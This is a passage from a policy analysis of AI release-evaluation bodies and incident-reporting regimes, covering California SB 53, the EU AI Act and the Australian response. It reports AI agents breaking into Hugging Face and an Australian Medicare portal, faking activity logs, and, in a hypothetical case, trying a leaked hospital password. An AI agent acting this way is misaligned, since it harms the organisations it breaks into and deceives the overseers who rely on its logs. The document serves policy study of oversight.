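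Under the Accord, the auditor's job is to check the company's controls, so it may never test this particular model. If it does find the danger, it tells the internal team and the board committee. The committee can insist on a delay, but it belongs to the company, and its members would be overruling their own executives two days before a launch. If the company releases the model anyway, it may not have broken the Accord, which commits it to fix problems but not to hold back a model until it has fixed them. Even if the FTC brought a case, American law usually would not let it fine a company for a first deceptive promise. The FTC would normally seek an order and could ask for penalties only if the company violated it.

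In the EU, suppose an evaluator working for the developer discovers the danger. Developers that have signed the EU's code of practice send the AI Office a safety report at about the time of release, so the Commission may not learn of the danger until then. Even if it learned on Wednesday, it would have to consult a board of national representatives before a formal evaluation and would need serious evidence before restricting the model, which would almost certainly take more than two days. The Commission could act after Friday, and its penalties are much larger than any of the others.

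| Design | Who learns of the danger | Who can delay release | What defiance costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary agreement | The developer and the testing government | The developer; the US government, by other means | Goodwill |
| Industry body | The developer and the body | The developer, until a law requires a pass | Standing with peers; no agreed penalty |
| Accord auditor | The internal team, the auditor and a board committee | The company's own management and board | A possible FTC case |
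| EU | The developer, then the Commission | The developer before release; the Commission afterwards | Up to 3 per cent of turnover; access to the EU market |

To compare these penalties with the value of releasing on time, suppose the developer has a turnover of €40 billion a year and expects the new model to add €20 million a day. A 30-day delay would cost it €600 million, so bad publicity costing €100 million would not persuade it to wait. The largest EU fine it could face, €1.2 billion, would make delay worthwhile only if the developer thought it had at least an even chance of paying the whole amount.

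The power to restrict the model may matter more than the fine. If a quarter of the added revenue comes from the EU, losing that market for a year would cost more than €1.8 billion. But the developer can avoid that loss by holding the model back in the EU alone for 30 days, at a cost of €150 million, and releasing it everywhere else on Friday. European hospitals would then face attackers who use the model from other countries.

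### Which powers each task needs

To develop common evaluation methods, a body needs little more than the power to convene its members and publish guidance, and the ten-member network can already do both. Its difficulty is the unsettled science, which more authority over its members would not fix.

Access is harder to secure, though developers do gain something from good testers. When Anthropic signed its 2024 agreement, its co-founder Jack Clark said that the institute's expertise would help the company find and reduce risks. This is a good reason to expect voluntary access to continue in ordinary times, but a weaker one when a test could delay a valuable release or the developer's government objects. A body that must see every model needs a legal right to it, with a penalty for refusal, as the EU has. It also needs an agreement with the developer's home government, because the events of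 September suggest that companies will put that government first.

Evaluators should also have access to more than the finished model, because they cannot tell from the model alone whether the company ignored its own engineers' warnings. The Forum therefore asks for private conversations with staff. OpenAI's rules on unapproved employees show how a company can grant access and still control what an evaluator hears.

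A body that publishes evaluations needs the right to release its findings without the developer's consent. Otherwise, customers and insurers see only the results that developers choose to share. There is a case for secrecy, as with ICAO's security audits, but an evaluation body could publish its verdict and withhold its method. The Forum's time-limited redactions would allow this.

Because of antitrust law, only a government can safely give a body the power to stop a release. The body also has to use that power quickly and allow for mistakes. Suppose that 50 in every 1,000 new models are dangerous, and that a test catches 80 per cent of them but wrongly flags 10 per cent of the safe ones. It will flag 40 dangerous models and 95 safe ones, so about 70 per cent of the releases stopped because of the test would have been harmless.

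A second, independent test with the same accuracy would flag 32 of the 40 dangerous models and about 10 of the 95 safe ones. More than three-quarters of the models stopped would then be dangerous, but the two tests together would let through 18 of the 50 dangerous models. The rates in this example are invented. Two evaluators who use the same methods would tend to make the same mistakes, which is a drawback of common methods and an argument for the Forum's condition that companies take in several evaluators with different expertise.

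These numbers support a short, automatic hold rather than a permanent ban. A serious finding would pause the release for perhaps 30 days while another tester repeated the test, and the pause would end unless a regulator extended it. The default matters, as it did with NERC's fines. Under the EU's present rules, a model goes on sale unless the Commission acts, so delay helps the developer. An automatic hold would give the developer a strong reason to help the second tester finish quickly. A tester that could trigger a hold would need protection from the developer and would have to answer for careless findings.

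### Objections to a more powerful body

If a body has power over releases, companies have a reason to try to capture it. The companies would fund Hassabis's body. Under the Accord, each company chooses its own auditor, which may hope to be hired again the next year. Wheeler warned that a process limited to companies "solves the companies' problems" while governments appear to be acting. The Forum's rules on funding and retaliation would help protect evaluators' independence, but only if developers accept them.

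A government can capture a body too. TechCentral's report on Hassabis's plan raised the worry that the Trump administration might use the body as an instrument. After the June shutdown, the R Street Institute, a think tank, called export controls a "standing policy tool" for use against any inconvenient company. A statute limiting the grounds for stopping a release would give some protection. Without one, the government already faces fewer limits than a formal regulator would.

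Large developers may also shape the rules to suit themselves. Under the reported plan for the Standards Authority, Meta and many developers of open-source models would not take part in the first round, yet its standards could later apply to them if their models became capable enough. Cato makes the same complaint about the Accord, which gives smaller companies no say in standards that courts might one day treat as normal practice. Hassabis would exempt start-ups and academic systems. That lowers their costs, but the exemption must depend on what a model can do rather than its maker's size, since a small company could build a dangerous model.

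A body with more power might also lose the cooperation it has now. A developer risks little by showing a model to AISI today, but it would have a reason to share late, share less, or dispute every test if the body it showed the model to could block the release. Aviation avoids some of this by having NASA receive reports while the FAA punishes. That division would only partly work here, because a tester who finds a serious danger can hardly keep it from the authority that could stop the release. Evaluators could share minor findings only with the developer and pass on those above an agreed threshold, as NASA passes on reports of crimes and accidents. The body would still lose some goodwill, and it would lose the most if it gained the power to punish without a right to demand access.

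Finally, some developers are out of reach. Hassabis wants his tests to apply to every frontier model whatever its country of origin, but he does not explain how an American body would make Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Zhipu AI submit theirs. The EU partly solves this problem because its law applies to anyone who offers a model there, so a Chinese company that wants European customers has to comply. This works much less well for open models, whose developers publish the weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Zhipu has released its latest model this way. A regulator that orders a recall can remove such a model from official sites, but not from the computers of people who have already downloaded it.

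## How much authority does an AI incident-sharing body need?

Tests before release cannot find every danger, and some of the most serious AI incidents of 2026 happened while developers were still testing or training their models. AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, broke into other organisations' computers. Developers build their models in similar ways, so a failure at one company is a useful warning to the rest. But filing a report can embarrass a company, and most of the benefit goes to its competitors and the public.

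*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) defines an incident as an event that caused or could have caused real harm, which includes near misses. It adds that there was no agreed definition in July 2025. A company has to report only what the rules count as an incident, so the definition determines how much it must share.

### Sharing by choice

According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), members of the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, have agreed to share information about risks to national security and public safety. The agreement covers flaws that could make a model unsafe, attempts to break into models or tamper with them, and new abilities that could cause large-scale harm. The Institute found it unclear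 how the companies use the agreement, so outsiders cannot tell how many warnings members have exchanged or whether a member that withheld one would face consequences.

The Forum's brief, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, argues that warnings should quickly reach people who can act on them. But the Forum's own agreement connects only its members, and an organisation that a member's agent has attacked may not be one of them.

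On 4 August 2026 an alliance of more than 120 technology organisations, including the chip maker Nvidia, proposed a wider arrangement called the Shared AI Findings Exchange. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* describes a draft under which companies would report incidents and near misses in confidence, warn any organisation affected and study the causes together. The exchange could then publish tests and guidance. It would focus on learning, without assigning blame or enforcing rules, and no single company could control its findings.

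The draft resembles NASA's reporting system for pilots, but the exchange has no regulator's penalty to waive, which is the benefit that makes reporting to NASA attractive. A company could also read everyone else's reports and file none of its own, as participants in the US government's cyber-threat scheme could. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told Infosecurity Magazine that near misses would be the most valuable reports, because an agent that tests a boundary and fails never makes the news. That also makes them the easiest incidents for a company to keep quiet.

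### Reporting by law

California's Senate Bill 53, which became law in September 2025, requires developers of the most powerful models to report any "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the law, gives four kinds:

- Someone steals, alters or gets unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this leads to death or injury.
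- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. Such a risk involves death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion of damage, from one incident.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Deception in an evaluation designed to bring it out does not count.

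A developer has 15 days to report an incident after discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Only the state's Attorney General can sue over a breach, and only if the developer had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year. The penalty is up to $1 million per violation. The Office must review the reports, but the law does not expressly let it inspect a company or demand more evidence. The public cannot obtain the reports under California's records law. From 2027 the Office must send the legislature and governor an anonymized annual summary.

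Legislators weakened the bill before passing it. A California Assembly analysis lists amendments that narrowed some categories of incident to those that actually cause harm and lowered the maximum penalty, which had been $10 million. According to the San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, a New York bill at the time would have required companies to report hacking even if it only had the potential to cause serious harm.

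The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents, and what they are doing about them, to the AI Office without undue delay. The Act's definition covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of duties that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* points out that the law does not make clear how serious an incident must be.

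| Channel | What a company should report | Who receives it | Penalty for silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Flaws, attacks on models and dangerous abilities | Other members | None known |
| Shared AI Findings Exchange (draft) | Incidents and near misses | The exchange and affected organisations | None proposed |
| California | Mainly incidents that have already caused death, injury or catastrophic damage | Office of Emergency Services | Up to $1 million per violation |
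| EU | Serious incidents | AI Office | Up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July 2026, during an internal OpenAI test of the agents' hacking abilities. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI realised on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, according to its technical report. But Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that OpenAI had noticed irregular activity as early as May.

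European Commission officials said on 31 July that OpenAI had told them privately about its role before making it public, and that Anthropic had done the same with its own models' hacking of three companies. The Indian Express reported their comments in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director of California's Office of Emergency Services, told legislators on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Nobody had died or been injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion. The law's deception provision might have applied, because the agents had faked some of their activity logs and the test was meant to measure hacking rather than deception. But the incident would also have had to show a materially greater catastrophic risk, and the developer makes that judgement first.

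Most of what the public knows about the attack comes from OpenAI and the investigators it let in. METR and Redwood Research, two AI research organisations, could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although the irregular activity had begun in May. They agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well the company had investigated and fixed the problem. Their report explained a great deal about the agents' behaviour, but it could not establish what the company knew before the attack or why it carried on, which a regulator would probably ask first.

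The EU's rules do not require an independent investigation either, as GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* points out. But the AI Office can demand information, and did so after finding the two companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relies on a Euronews report. Constantin's *AI must remain under human direction* (2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the EU AI Act covers these events. The Act mainly governs models that companies offer in the EU, so it is unclear whether it covers an incident during a company's own tests. Bastians and Herbosch argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026) that the Hugging Face attack was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

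Two smaller incidents suggest they are right to worry. Independent researchers reported in September that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May. OpenAI said its agents had used the site for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm that they had tried to exploit security flaws. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the company had filed no incident report. Other researchers found that 3,103 agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's had used a German wiki as a notice board, making 14,666 edits. Euractiv says OpenAI did not report that incident either. ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026) says a Commission spokesman confirmed receiving a report from OpenAI when he discussed the wiki, but he may have meant the one about Hugging Face. If Euractiv is right, OpenAI filed a report under the EU's rules on an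 attack that the victim had already disclosed, but not on the two incidents that outsiders discovered.

### The breach in Australia

In June an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicines in Australia. It could not get what it wanted by normal means, so it hacked into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what happened next from documents that the government gave to parliament:

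| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has a record of the breach | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the flaw, tell Australia's signals intelligence agency and take the portal offline | 88 |
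| 17 September | The responsible minister's advisers hear of it | 90 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute hear of it | 92 |

OpenAI had no clear legal duty to tell anyone in Australia. Disclosure is currently up to the companies, according to the Czech magazine Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a reposted news story, reports that the agent broke no existing law and that the police opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime.

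A duty to report would have shortened only part of the delay. OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the breach and at least 29 more to send the email, and the government then took another nine to tell its own AI experts. California's 15-day limit would not have applied, because the breach injured nobody. If it had applied, the email would have arrived about two weeks earlier, but OpenAI would not have had to look for the breach any sooner, because the limit runs from discovery.

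OpenAI sent its warning to a public inbox that staff check once a day, and nearly 36 hours passed before anyone saw it. TechRadar's *OpenAI’s AI accessed government files, and its disclosure email was weirdly cheerful* reports that the company later admitted it should have shared its early findings sooner. An incident-sharing body with a duty officer would have dealt with the inbox problem at little cost and without any power over OpenAI.

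The victim also wanted a say in when the breach became public. OpenAI had just promised to publish incidents that were "ready for disclosure" within six business days, and the minister's staff worried that it would announce the breach before the government was ready. The agency's security chief said he would ask OpenAI to publish nothing without mutual agreement. A shared body would therefore have to deal with both victims and developers who wanted to control the timing of disclosure.

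### Proposed remedies

GovAI, a research organisation, observes that the public learned of the recent incidents from independent researchers, victims, government testers and the companies themselves. Its brief, by Zaheed Kara, recommends changes to American state laws and the EU's rules:

1. Make near misses reportable.
2. Include incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use.
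3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. Make it easier to tell whose agent did something.
5. Specify which data developers must keep.
6. Try out safe harbours to encourage early and candid reports.
7. Make developers plan how to fix failures, check that they do it, and share the lessons across the industry.

The first two recommendations clearly cover the Hugging Face attack and the Australian breach. The safe harbour is the least certain part, and GovAI proposes only a pilot. A government can waive its own penalties, as the FAA does, but an AI developer may be more afraid of how customers, investors and foreign regulators would react.

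In October 2026 a group of scientists wrote a letter asking for an international body to keep a registry of AI incidents. A registry could show that AI agents from several companies were failing in the same way in different countries. But it would depend on what companies and governments chose to report, and the World Health Organization's experience with Covid-19 suggests that a treaty duty to report does not guarantee full reporting.

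Australia has gone furthest towards a new law. On 10 November the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced that companies with the most advanced models would have to notify the government rapidly of incidents and allow independent evaluation. According to *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), an analysis by the Australian law firm Piper Alderman, a new regulator would enforce these duties with "significant penalties", and the country's AI Safety Institute would supply technical expertise. The government has not yet defined which companies and incidents the rules would cover, or how quickly companies would have to report.

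OpenAI and Anthropic had already told parliament that they would welcome a reporting duty. Such a duty would also bind their rivals, so a company that reported an incident would no longer stand out from competitors that kept quiet about theirs.

The plan leaves open whether a report could be used against the company that files it. Australia already has "limited use" protections, which restrict how regulators can use some of the information that companies disclose after a cyber incident. A parliamentary committee recommended extending them to AI companies. A government review of the Medicare breach recommended exploring something similar, and the government accepted all 18 of its recommendations. But the November announcement does not mention these protections. HeadTopics reports that companies that report promptly can expect some protection from penalties, and that officials will consider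 a criminal offence of failing to prevent harm by an AI model. A company whose report might expose it to prosecution would want its lawyers to review it closely before filing, so the protections and the offence need to be designed together.

In *Trust but Verify*, a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe California's Senate Bill 53 as a way to gather evidence for later policy. Under the law, companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and the government checks their claims. They call the law a critical first step, and say California must make sure the state learns enough about serious incidents.

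The reporting threshold works against that aim. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said in August that when the law passed, no leading company had been dangerous enough to meet it. She also said it was unclear whether anyone was complying. If nothing crosses the threshold, companies can comply without telling the state anything, and the annual summary may make an eventful year look quiet.

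*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* suggests a financial incentive that would not depend on a court. Developers would pay a deposit before joining a reporting scheme and get it back in stages as long as they took part in good faith. As with the treaty deposit discussed earlier, a company that expects to hide things would not join.

### A near miss that only the company knows about

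Suppose an agent in a training run cannot find a figure it needs. It finds a password that a hospital accidentally left online and tries it, but the hospital has already changed the password, so the attempt fails. The developer's monitoring software flags the attempt three weeks later. The hospital has noticed nothing, and the developer, which is about to release a product based on the model, would rather keep quiet.

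Under the draft rules of the Shared AI Findings Exchange, a participating company would report the attempt in confidence and warn the hospital. Other developers could then check whether their own agents try passwords they find online. But the company could keep the attempt secret by staying out of the exchange, or by joining and not reporting it.

Current law probably would not require a report either. Nobody was hurt and the agent did not deceive its developer, so the incident does not meet California's definition. The EU's definition requires harm. The AI Office could ask the company how it monitors its agents, but it has no reason to ask about this hospital. An engineer who wanted to report the incident would have little legal protection. California law protects certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, and one failed login is unlikely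 to qualify.

Under GovAI's design, the attempt would be reportable, because near misses and training runs would both count. The company would have to keep the logs, and the hospital's records might show whose agent had tried to get in. A failed login might not be serious enough for an independent investigation, but the company would have to plan a fix and show that it had carried it out.

The earlier reporting condition, which compares the cost of reporting with the expected cost of silence, shows how much each change matters. Suppose, with invented figures, that reporting an incident would cost a company $20 million in bad publicity and delay, that being discovered after hiding it would cost $60 million, and that the chance of discovery is 5 per cent. The extra fine for hiding the incident is California's maximum of $1 million. Silence then has an expected cost of about $3 million, so the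 company keeps quiet.

| Change | Cost of reporting | Expected cost of silence | Does the company report? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $20 million | $3 million | No |
| Reports stay confidential | $4 million | $3 million | No |
| Outsiders can identify the agent, so the chance of discovery is 20 per cent | $20 million | $12 million | No |
| Both | $4 million | $12 million | Yes |

The government would need a $340 million penalty for concealing a failed login to get the same result from fines alone, and no legislature is likely to approve that. Identifying agents is probably the most useful of GovAI's seven recommendations for incidents like this one, because it lets a victim discover what the developer would not report.

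### Chilled reports, leaks and duplicate duties

A strict reporting duty could make companies look less carefully for failures. OpenAI found the Australian breach by reviewing what it described as billions of evaluation and training runs. A company that expected a penalty for each failure it found would have a reason to skip such a review, and if it did, a deadline that runs from discovery would never start. Requiring companies to keep logs helps only if someone reads the logs. Lawmakers could instead require regular searches of the logs and treat any failures found that way leniently.

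Requiring near misses to be reported could also produce too many reports. If one run in a million led to a near miss, a billion runs would produce 1,000 near misses. A body could manage that many, since NASA handles far more from aviation, but only if it had enough analysts to pick out the important ones. The Carnegie report lists sorting incident information among the choices California must make early.

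A leaked incident report can also do damage, because it may describe a flaw that nobody has fixed yet. Services Australia took its portal offline five days after OpenAI's email, and anyone who had seen the email in the meantime would have known where to attack. A published test of whether agents can exploit a weakness can also reveal that weakness to attackers. A shared body should therefore warn the affected organisation first and publish the general lesson after the repair.

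Removing names from AI incident reports offers less protection than it does in aviation. NASA's reporters are hidden among hundreds of thousands of pilots, but only a handful of companies train the most powerful models, so a reader could often guess which one had filed a report. The body may have to combine several incidents before publishing, or wait until the details are out of date. Either would make the lessons less useful, which is a reason to give other developers' security teams a fuller version in confidence.

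Duplicate duties are the least serious of the three risks now, because existing duties cover so little. They will matter more as other governments pass their own laws. According to the Carnegie report, Senate Bill 53 has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. A company whose agent attacked targets in several countries might have to file several reports, each with its own definitions, form and deadline, while still trying to stop the attack.

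California's law offers a partial answer by letting the Office of Emergency Services accept compliance with an equivalent rule in place of its own, but only if that rule is federal. A shared body could establish a common reporting form without any power over governments, because they would only need to settle on the same one. Agreeing on which incidents to report would be harder, since governments disagree about how much they want to know and some companies would lobby for the narrowest definition.

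### Which powers the body should hold itself

Reporting systems rely on four powers: requiring reports, protecting reporters, investigating, and following up. An AI incident-sharing body does not need all of them, because a government can hold some on its behalf.

Confidentiality is the one thing an AI incident-sharing body cannot rely on others to provide. The body must be able to promise that it will share a report only as its published rules allow, and to keep that promise when a regulator or a rival asks to see the report. California's arrangement is weaker. The Office of Emergency Services receives the reports and only the Attorney General can sue, which resembles the division between NASA and the FAA, but the law does not forbid the Attorney General to use a report against the company that filed it. Only a government can add that protection, by waiving its own penalties or limiting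 lawsuits.

A government should also have the power to require reports. An industry body that punished a member for not reporting would run into the antitrust limits described earlier, and the member could leave. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* examines nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries and considers the roles of both compulsory reporting thresholds and voluntary channels. For AI, a reasonable threshold would be unauthorised access to someone else's system, whether or not it caused harm. The Hugging Face attack and the Australian breach would have crossed it, while the failed login would go through the voluntary channel. The drawback is that companies would decide whether to report the least visible near misses. But a duty to report every failed attempt would be hard to enforce and would encourage companies to keep poorer records.

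Investigation needs both. The body should have its own technical staff, because few governments employ many people who can work out why an agent behaved as it did. But investigators who depend on the company's permission may have to accept limits like those OpenAI set for METR and Redwood. After a serious incident, a government should be able to appoint the body's staff as its own investigators, with a legal right to logs and interviews. The Commission can already appoint independent experts to evaluate a model.

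The body can do most of the follow-up itself. It can publish lessons, ask each developer what it has changed and name those that do not answer. It should not be able to order a change, because developers would then write their reports as if to a regulator. If a developer ignored a serious warning, the body could refer the warning to a regulator without handing over the original report, as long as its rules had said in advance that it might do this.

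Until Congress passes a general law on AI, a shared body would have to rely on the compulsory powers of California, the EU and eventually Australia. It would have almost no power over a developer that did no business in any of them.
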